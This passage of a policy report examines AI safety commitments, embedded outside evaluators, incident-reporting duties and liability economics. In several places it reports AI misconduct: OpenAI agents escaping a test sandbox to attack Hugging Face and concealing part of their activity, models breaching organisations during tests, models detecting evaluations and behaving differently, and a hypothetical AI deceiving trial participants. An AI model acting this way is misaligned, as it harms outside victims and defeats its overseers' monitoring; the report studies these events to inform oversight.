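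The missing deadlines were set on 3 December, when administration officials met the six companies. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by then how they will put their internal controls in place, and they committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is softer, since each company only "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January to review compliance.

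The dates are an improvement because they give outsiders something to check. In January, a journalist can ask each of the six companies which auditor it has hired. A company with no answer will look bad but will owe no penalty. The order of the dates is a little odd, since an auditor hired by the end of December may have to wait a month for the minimum standards.

### Evaluators inside the companies

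Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. These outside experts would work there with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised on 12 September to do the same. The pledge was more demanding than the accord, which does not specify what an auditor may see.

This kind of access could fix the weak step in the reputational mechanism. Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything about their safety work. Anthropic cites details that would help malicious actors and commercial secrets such as how it trains its models. An evaluator inside the company can read that material and tell the public what it implies without publishing it. Wang and colleagues could not find out how a company guards its model weights if it did not disclose this, but an embedded evaluator might.

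Letting testers study how a company trained its model could also make testing more reliable. Rost notes that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, so a tester who sees only the finished product may be misled. However, Rost doubts that even full access to a model's weights and training logs solves the problem.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations soon set out what the pledge would have to involve. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, they asked for:

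- evaluators with no other significant business with the company, full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings;
- several evaluating organisations with different expertise, free to disagree in public;
- openness about methods, findings and the limits of access;
- protection against retaliation, including funding that survives a harsh report;
- the same access as the senior staff who do comparable work inside the company.

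The letter is a useful yardstick because its signatories wrote it before either company announced its terms. They also described embedded evaluation as a complement to broader outside oversight, not a replacement.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator did badly on the first condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that the company had named Accenture, a consultancy it would pay directly and already ran a joint business group with. Reuters then reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

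Anthropic announced much better terms for METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The details come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

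| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the company may hold back | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information withheld for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
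| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it prints |

On these terms, Anthropic has come close to keeping its promise with one evaluator. Its other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval before it publishes.

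OpenAI has kept less of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scope is very narrow. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

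Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's own summary, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI also may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These are serious protections that let readers tell roughly where the gaps are, but they do not supply the missing information.

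The other two assessors have smaller or different jobs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to assess whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Mowshowitz also says that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge when it presented the programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company described the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The accord, signed 17 days after the pledge, requires only an independent assessment, and OpenAI's programme plausibly meets that requirement. A company that has made two promises on the same subject can cite the easier one. Mowshowitz still thinks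 people should be glad of the programme, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three staff members for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot easily settle who is right. But one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up, and evaluators working inside a company learn less if its employees are worried about their jobs.

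Two of the evaluators, Apollo and SecureBio, have also received grants from the AI Safety Fund, whose donors include Anthropic and OpenAI. The open letter's signatories objected only to payment that depends on the findings, not to all company funding, and a small field may have few other sources of money. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and either can decline to renew an arrangement. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026), Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. Neither the pledges nor the accord obliges a company to delay a model because an evaluator thinks it dangerous.

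### What promises can do that statutes cannot

The main advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic about five weeks after the September pledges, while the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. Frontier models change a great deal in that time, and a company that finds its commitments unworkable can change them quickly, whereas a legislature might need another session. But the same freedom allowed Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause, so speed is an advantage only while the company wants to improve its commitments.

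Voluntary commitments also let people try a rule before enacting it. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of how the 2023 commitments worked, accept that voluntary measures allow companies to test different approaches and to use one approach across several countries. Embedded evaluation needs this kind of trial because nobody had settled what an evaluator may publish after a private conversation with an engineer, or who decides whether a redaction is justified. OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying different answers, and by the middle of 2027 legislators may be able to see which produced the more informative reports, whereas in September 2026 they would have had to guess. The AI Evaluator Forum letter's signatories want conditions like theirs standardised, codified and enforced, which suggests that they see the present arrangements as provisional.

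A third advantage is that a promise by some companies could put pressure on the least willing one, which reputation often fails to do. The pressure would come through the courts, because American judges look to industry standards in negligence cases. If all six signatories hire outside auditors, and a developer that never signed hires none and its model then injures people, the victims' lawyers can ask why it skipped a precaution that its competitors took.

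That route is available only after someone has been hurt and has sued, and a judge may decide that an unsigned promise proves little about what was reasonable. A developer can also defend poor practice by showing that it is common, although that excuse failed in the tugboat case. A company that expects a court to read its commitments has a reason to word them loosely. "Robust internal controls", the phrase in the accord, is much easier to defend in court than a list of tests the company promised to run and did not.

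## Incident reporting with and without a legal duty

The September accord commits six companies to keeping their models out of other people's computer systems. None of its four layers commits them to telling the system's owner or a government when a model gets in anyway. Several developers had failures of this kind in 2026, so we can compare what they disclosed voluntarily with what the law would have required.

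### What a reporting duty requires

California's duty begins with a "critical safety incident". The text of the Act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds:

- someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authority, and a death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
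- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the deception trigger can apply when nobody has been hurt and the losses are moderate.

A developer that discovers such an incident has 15 days to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report to the state need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

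New York's Act has the same deception trigger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its 72-hour reporting deadline is clearer, because the period starts when the company has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. As Infobae reported, an emergency call to the police within 24 hours does not replace the report to the state.

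When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose an engineer finds strong signs on 1 March that a model has been deceiving the team that monitors it, and the company finishes its investigation on 20 March. In New York the report would be due on 4 March. In California it would be due on 16 March if the engineer's finding counts as discovery, but on 4 April if discovery means the end of the investigation.

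The European Union's rules cover more kinds of harm. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Signatories also agree to send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it.

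| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act with its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer | Providers of models that pose systemic risk |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
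| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | A yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information | A yearly report summarising the incident reports received | No routine publication |

WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* is the source for the New York entry on publication, and adds that members of the public can report suspected incidents. California also accepts reports from the public.

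In all three places, the maximum penalty for hiding an incident is the same as for other breaches of the main duties. California's $1 million ceiling gives a large developer little reason to report, especially as the Attorney General would first have to find out about the incident. The California Act's protection for employees may give it a stronger reason. A developer may not retaliate against an employee with responsibility for these risks who tells the Attorney General, on reasonable grounds, that the company has broken the Act. If such an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to, say, her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Much of this protection's usefulness depends on the reporting duty. Where a company has only promised to report incidents, an employee who reveals a hidden one may have no violation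 to point to, and would instead have to show a specific and substantial danger to the public.

The Act also lets California accept a federal standard in place of its own. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets reporting standards at least as strict, Cal OES can designate it, and a developer can then comply by meeting those standards. A developer that chooses this route and fails to meet the federal standards violates the California Act, even if the federal document is only guidance. The state can therefore make a voluntary standard binding, but it may no longer receive the reports itself, because the designated document doesn't have to require developers to report to California.

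### The incidents of 2026

In each event in the table below, a company's models acted outside the limits the company had meant to set, mostly during tests. The dates for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, come mainly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The German case comes from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Where the table gives only a month, the gap is given as the range of values possible for that month.

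| Event | When it happened | Who disclosed it, and when | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so before the end of the month | 5 days from the start of the attack to Hugging Face's notice; 9 days to OpenAI's finding |
| OpenAI agents took over a German website | May | Reuters, in September | At least 93 days |
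| Incident involving OpenAI and the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | June | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September | 72 to 101 days |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 30 July | 91 to 120 days from the earliest events |
| Incident in a test of Google's Gemini | May | Google confirmed it in September, after a press report | At least 93 days |

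The statutory deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours run from when a company discovers an incident, and a company may not notice for months that a test went wrong. Anthropic, for example, could have learned of the April events shortly before it disclosed them. Four of the five gaps are much longer than either deadline, but they measure how long the outside world went without the information, including any time before the company itself knew.

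The attack on Hugging Face is the only case in the table with a clear discovery date. Counting from 20 July, a report would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July under the European Code's five-day limit, and 4 August in California. OpenAI published its account before the Californian deadline, though no law required it to. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson also told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. This counts in favour of voluntary disclosure.

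OpenAI had little choice about the timing, though. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so people were already looking for the attacker. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had also acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May, at least 50 days before 20 July. Outsiders can't tell whether that activity should have alerted it to what was coming. The events that no victim had publicised took much longer to come out, and two of them were first reported by a journalist.

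Publicity may also have prompted other companies to disclose incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar ones days after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It is easier to admit to a failure when a competitor has just admitted to a worse one. But this works only after one company has disclosed first, and when KQED published its article, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only developers that had disclosed any failure to contain a model.

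### Which law covered them

California's Act was in force throughout, but state officials concluded that it did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which left only the Act's deception trigger. That trigger excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED explained the officials' conclusion by saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. METR's investigation found that some of the agents had concealed part of their activity. A lawyer could argue that this was deception outside the excluded kind of test, and another could reply that it did not show "materially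 increased catastrophic risk". Unless a court disagrees, the official view means in practice that OpenAI broke no reporting duty in California by not sending a report.

Mission Local reported that the Act did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the German website either. Under the same tests, the Medicare and Gemini incidents would be reportable only if they involved a death or injury, catastrophic harm, or deception of the required kind. New York's Act was not yet in force, and even if it had been, its shorter deadline would not have affected an event that was not reportable.

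The European rules come closer to requiring a report, because the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The duty to report would also depend on how serious the breach was. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company sent one. None of this shows that anyone broke European law.

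KQED points out that California's data-breach law requires companies to disclose that they have been hacked, but that no comparable rule requires a developer to tell the public that its model did the hacking.

Californians disagree about whether the state's reporting threshold is a mistake. Cal OES told Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the Act, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, now wants the Act "amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

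Gailmard, Spence and colleagues make a respectable case for a narrow duty in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a study of how American agencies collect reports of harm from medicines, vehicles and other products. They warn that a broad or vague duty can swamp the agency with poor reports, and recommend that an AI law start with a compulsory tier for narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reports. California has roughly such a compulsory tier, but its threshold for "severe" is very high for a law meant to help the state learn about risks early. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for later policy, and says that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A report of an AI agent breaking into another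 company's servers seems a good example of the evidence such a law is meant to collect. The legislature could lower the threshold to cover any unauthorised access to an outside system, without requiring companies to report every failed test.

### What California has received

The public cannot tell whether any developer has filed an incident report in California. Companies submit reports through a confidential portal, and the portal's page on Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center site gives no figures. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that none of the frontier companies had met the Act's reporting thresholds when it passed.

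The first yearly report is due on 1 January 2027. An August 2026 copy of the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the page that will list these reports, showed the due dates and no filings. The report may contain little detail, because the Act requires anonymised and aggregated information, and with so few frontier developers, an incident would be hard to describe without identifying the company. A count of zero could mean that nothing reportable happened, that companies read the triggers narrowly, or that one of them hid an incident.

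The individual reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but CalMatters (2025) reported that even those copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The government therefore learns far more from the duty than the public does. This may be good enough if the goal is to get facts to an authority that can act, provided that the authority has staff who can understand them.

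Every large developer must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. These summaries could include events too small to count as critical incidents, if the developer considers them relevant to its assessment, but only the developer and the state government will know about them.

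### Databases, shared warnings and invited investigators

Foundations and companies already pay for ways of learning from AI failures that need no legal duty. The oldest well-known example is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems. Sean McGregor founded it in 2018 with the non-profit Partnership on AI, and a separate non-profit now runs it and asks the public for donations. McGregor (2026) lists its achievements in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, based its common framework for reporting AI incidents partly on the database's work, which has done more than any statute to establish what an AI incident is. That framework then led to work on international standards.

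The database collects what is already public. Its editors could have added the attack on Hugging Face on 16 July, because the victim had described it, but they could not have added the May incident at Google until the press found it. McGregor hoped that companies and governments would contribute records, and he admits that this has not happened as he wanted. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) finds that databases of this kind often lack the information needed to work out why something went wrong, and that most of the top contributors to this one come from civil society. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical American industries, from nuclear power to rail, and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases. A bigger grant would pay for more editors, but they would still have no access to a developer's logs.

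Companies can also warn each other. The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and that July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a centre for sharing information on AI security threats across critical industries. Such sharing can be faster and more technical than a report to a state office. If one developer finds that a widely used testing tool fails to contain its agents, its competitors need the details the same day, and a plain statement filed 15 days later would help them little. Companies have good reason to keep such details within a small group, because publishing an unrepaired weakness helps attackers.

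In a voluntary incident exchange, each company chooses what to share, and it has a reason to withhold anything that embarrasses it or helps a rival. A developer that stays outside the group, perhaps because it is careless, neither gives nor receives warnings. The exchange can make its members safer, but government and the public may hear nothing about their accidents, including which members keep having them.

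An outside investigation that the developer invites comes much closer to substituting for a legal duty. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, examine what its agents had done. The two groups published their findings in late August. METR reported that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack and described how the agents reasoned and cooperated. A report under California's Act, which uses a four-item form, would have included almost none of this.

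OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. According to Mission Local, it restricted the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They also did not assess whether it acted appropriately on what it knew at the time. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the investigators had done a good job but noted that their report hardly covered OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

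Because of these limits, the account covers the agents thoroughly but includes little about the company. It is very useful to researchers who want to prevent the next breakout, but much less useful to an official deciding whether the company was careless, because the questions she would ask were excluded. OpenAI still deserves some credit for inviting anyone, since several companies in the table have published no comparable outside study. However, a company with more to hide could choose not to invite outsiders.

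### Evidence that a company cannot refuse

Public authorities can ask the questions that OpenAI excluded. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, was investigating several developers. The FTC can demand documents and sworn testimony, and go to court if a company refuses. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores such a request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

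In the Hugging Face case, members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", Mission Local reported. A letter from a member of Congress carries some political weight, but the company can decline to answer it. Only a subpoena, which a committee or a court can enforce, would compel the company to respond.

Compelled evidence also has drawbacks. Investigations by prosecutors and regulators are slow and can end in a settlement that leaves the public with few of the facts. METR and Redwood reported about six weeks after the attack, which few official inquiries could match. Lawyers will also answer an FTC demand as narrowly as they safely can, whereas an engineer may tell a researcher she trusts something the researcher did not know to ask about. Authorities also cannot investigate events they have not heard about. Bonta's inquiry followed a public disclosure that no law had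 required, so his power to compel evidence depended in practice on someone's willingness to speak first. A reporting duty with a lower threshold would have removed that dependence.

### Candour and the fear of lawsuits

McGregor's explanation for why companies have contributed so little to his database is also an objection to reporting duties. A person who sues over a product has to show that it did harm, so a company's internal record of the harm its AI has done is excellent evidence against it. The plaintiff's lawyers can demand that record through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each party must hand over relevant documents. He cites a jury verdict against Meta and Google in March 2026 over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits awaiting the result. Because an engineer's honest account of what went wrong may become the plaintiff's best evidence, the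 safest course for the company's lawyers is to make sure nobody writes one.

Penalties can have the same effect. Wei and Heim distinguish two aims of incident reporting, learning from accidents and holding someone responsible for them. They find that systems rarely achieve both, because the aims require opposite designs. Companies will send fewer frank reports if the agency that receives them can also fine the sender. California's rules address only part of the problem. The public cannot request a company's incident report, but the Act does not prevent a court from ordering the company to give its copy to someone suing it.

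The objection is strongest for near misses and detailed accounts of causes, which depend on people volunteering what they know, and much weaker for reports that a serious accident has happened. If a model injures forty people, an authority needs to know within a week and should not have to wait until the company feels safe disclosing it.

American aviation handles the two kinds of information separately. When an aircraft crashes, federal rules require the operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately. The NTSB investigates the cause but has no power to regulate airlines, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue using other evidence. Wei and Heim note that companies are more willing to cooperate with the NTSB partly because participating gives them access to its findings.

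A pilot who descends to the wrong altitude, notices, and climbs back without an accident can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential and voluntary scheme. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, has the scheme run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes details that would identify the pilot. If the mistake was inadvertent and she reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not penalize her for it, even if it finds out some other way. The scheme gives no protection for accidents or crimes, so a pilot cannot use it to avoid the compulsory system. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary schemes run by a body that is not a regulator.

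Frontier AI has an early version of compulsory incident reporting and almost no confidential reporting. California encourages voluntary reports, but only of critical incidents involving models below the frontier threshold, and it offers nothing in return. A developer could write to the state about a smaller failure of a frontier model, but it would have no protection if the letter were later used in court.

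A foundation could pay for a confidential reporting scheme and hire engineers to read the reports, remove the names and publish the lessons. This would be an excellent use of safety funding. But the foundation could not promise a company relief from a fine or keep a document out of court, since only a regulator or a legislature can grant those protections. The pilot's bargain also depends on the FAA's power to penalise her, because she would have less reason to report if there were no penalty to escape. A confidential scheme for AI would thus be more useful alongside a binding duty, as a complement to it.

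Some features of aviation will not transfer easily to AI. There are so many pilots that removing the names from a report hides who wrote it, but a report that several hundred agents had broken into another company could have come from only a few developers. Individuals write most reports to the aviation scheme, often about their own mistakes. An AI engineer would usually be reporting on her employer's confidential work, and after the dismissals at OpenAI she might reasonably want legal protection first. McGregor suggests that governments begin with AI security incidents, because they have decades of experience collecting reports of software vulnerabilities, and companies find these less threatening than reports of harm. He sees promise in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define the kinds of incident and begin with voluntary reporting. Starting with security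 would be sensible, but officials would need to decide early how to classify a breakout. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it was a security incident for Hugging Face and a safety incident for OpenAI. If the scheme covers only the victim's security incident, the developer can again leave the reporting to someone else.

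## Liability as a deterrent compared with donations and subsidies

Filing an incident report gives officials the facts but costs the developer very little. Liability for the harm would cost far more, and a company that expects to be held liable has a reason to spend money on safety beforehand. Donations and subsidies also fund safety, sometimes with more money than the threat of liability would prompt a company to spend. Whether they can replace that threat depends on how much care a company would take under each.

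### What a firm saves by being careful

Economists who study accident law, Steven Shavell of Harvard prominent among them, treat care as something a firm buys. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause one large accident. It can spend x on care, which includes testing, safeguards and the revenue it gives up by releasing later. The chance of the accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The accident would do harm worth H, and the firm expects to pay a share q of that harm. If it cares only about money, it chooses x to minimise its own expected cost:

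x + p(x) · q · H

In this example, all sums are in millions of dollars. An accident causes harm H = 1,000, and its probability is p(x) = 0.1 · e^(−x/10) when the firm spends x on care. If the firm spends nothing, the probability is 10 per cent and the expected harm is 100. Every further 10 spent on care removes about 63 per cent of the remaining risk. A firm that expects to pay a fraction q of the harm keeps spending until another dollar of care would save it only a dollar in expected payments, which happens at x = 10 · ln(10q).

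| Situation | Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Firm's own expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays for all harm (q = 1) | 23 | 1% | 10 | 33 |
| Firm pays for a fifth (q = 0.2) | 7 | 5% | 50 | 17 |
| Firm pays for none (q = 0) | 0 | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| Firm pays for none but donates 23 to research | 0 | 10%, before any benefit from the research | 100, before any benefit | 23 |
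| Firm pays for a fifth and receives an 80% subsidy for care | 23, of which others pay 18 | 1% | 10 | 7 |

Under full liability, the firm spends the amount on care that minimizes the combined cost of care and remaining harm, which is 33. A firm that expects to pay a tenth of the harm or less spends nothing on care, because its first dollar would prevent $10 of expected harm but save the firm at most $1.

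These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how quickly spending reduces the risk from a real frontier model. The value of q also depends on both courts and the customers an accident can drive away.

### Fixed gifts and payments tied to care

If the firm that pays for none of its harm donates 23 to university researchers, it spends as much as a fully liable firm would have spent on care. But the donation is the same however long the firm tests its model, so it gives the firm no reason to test more, and the firm still spends nothing on care. The research would have to cut the risk by 90 per cent to match full liability. It could do so, and other developers might benefit too, but until the research reduces the risk, the firm's model is as dangerous as before.

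A discovery can also lead a firm to take less care. If it halves the chance of an accident at every level of spending, the firm with q = 0.2 stops spending 7 on care, because care would now save it less than that. Expected harm stays at 50, and the firm is 7 better off.

Other research complements liability because it produces a tool that works only if a company pays to use it. Suppose such a tool makes each dollar of care twice as effective. Expected harm falls from 10 to 5 at q = 1 and from 50 to 25 at q = 0.2, but it stays at 100 at q = 0 because the company doesn't use the tool.

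Unlike a gift, a subsidy rises with the care a firm takes. If a government pays 80 per cent of each dollar of care, the firm with q = 0.2 pays a fifth of the cost of care and a fifth of the harm. Because these shares are equal, it chooses the same level of care as a fully liable firm, which is 23. Taxpayers cover about 18 of that, and victims still bear four-fifths of any harm. At q = 0 the same subsidy has no effect, because care saves the firm no money and would still cost it 20 cents on the dollar.

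Subsidies also make it too cheap to release a dangerous product. Suppose the model is worth 20 to the firm and its customers together, but care and expected harm cost 33. A fully liable firm would expect to pay all 33, so it would not release the model. With the subsidy, the firm pays only about 7, so it releases the model even though the total cost exceeds the model's value.

A reward for reaching a set level of care can in principle deter carelessness as well as a penalty can, even at q = 0. A contract that brings in 25 of profit, open only to firms that spend 23 on care, would persuade a firm that never expected to pay damages. But somebody has to decide how much care is enough and check that the firm has taken it. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm regardless of how careful it was, so no official has to set or check the level of care. The firm can choose that level using what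 it knows about its own systems, and it pays for the resulting harm if it chooses badly.

### Why companies expect to pay only part of the harm

A court cannot collect money that a company does not have, so a developer with $200 million in assets that causes $1 billion of harm pays at most a fifth of it, even if the court makes no mistakes. Its q is therefore at most 0.2, and such a firm is called judgment-proof.

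Frontier developers are much richer, but they could do much more harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil considers an AI system that kills a million people. If a court awarded $10 million for each death, the damages would total $10 trillion, which no company or insurer could pay. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, one ten times larger costs the developer nothing extra. And if the disaster is bad enough that the courts stop working, nobody can sue.

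Compulsory insurance could help with harms between these extremes. Suppose the firm with $200 million must buy cover for the other $800 million. If the premium depends on how careful the firm is, the firm faces the full expected cost again and spends 23. If the insurer cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, both pay the same premium and spending falls back to 7. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers usually insist on a cap and might be unable to insure the most extreme AI risks.

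Insurance does not remove the need for liability either. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that companies have no reason to insure against harms they never expect to pay for. Even if a state made them buy a policy, its price would no longer reflect the risk.

Rich companies also avoid paying for some harm when victims cannot trace it. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login, she may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe. If she does learn it, she still has to connect the theft to something the developer did, even though other companies may have altered the model, hosted it or built the product around it. A final judgment can also take years or even decades.

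The effects of these weaknesses multiply. If victims can trace half of the harm, q is at most 0.5. A company that discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year values a dollar due in ten years at 39 cents, unless the court adds interest. Together they reduce q to about 0.19, even for a company that could afford every judgment against it. A q of 0.2 may therefore be a fair guess for a large developer as well as a poor one.

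Liability's deterrent effect also depends on a company's own estimate of the danger. Suppose five developers consider the same risky release and four decide against it. The fifth has underestimated the risk, so it expects to pay little in damages and goes ahead. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overvalues an object wins the auction. They see it as a strong reason for rules that bind every developer, whatever each believes about its own model.

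Liability cannot deter some harms because nobody could sue over them. Weil accepts that nobody could sue for damages over AI interference in an election. A developer whose publications helped its competitors catch up could not be sued for that either, even if the leading companies then rushed out unsafe products.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil nevertheless thinks liability is the best tool for most of the policy problems that AI raises. He wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He argues that negligence is too narrow a test. After a road accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he should have been driving such a large car. A developer that runs all the standard tests might likewise escape liability when a criminal gets past its safeguards, even if its engineers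 knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold, because the court would not consider whether it should have released the model.

For disasters too large to pay for, Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but the case also shows that its system deceives people against its makers' wishes, and a more cunning system might have waited for a chance to do something far worse. The court would therefore make the company pay for risking such a catastrophe, in addition to compensating the people who were injured.

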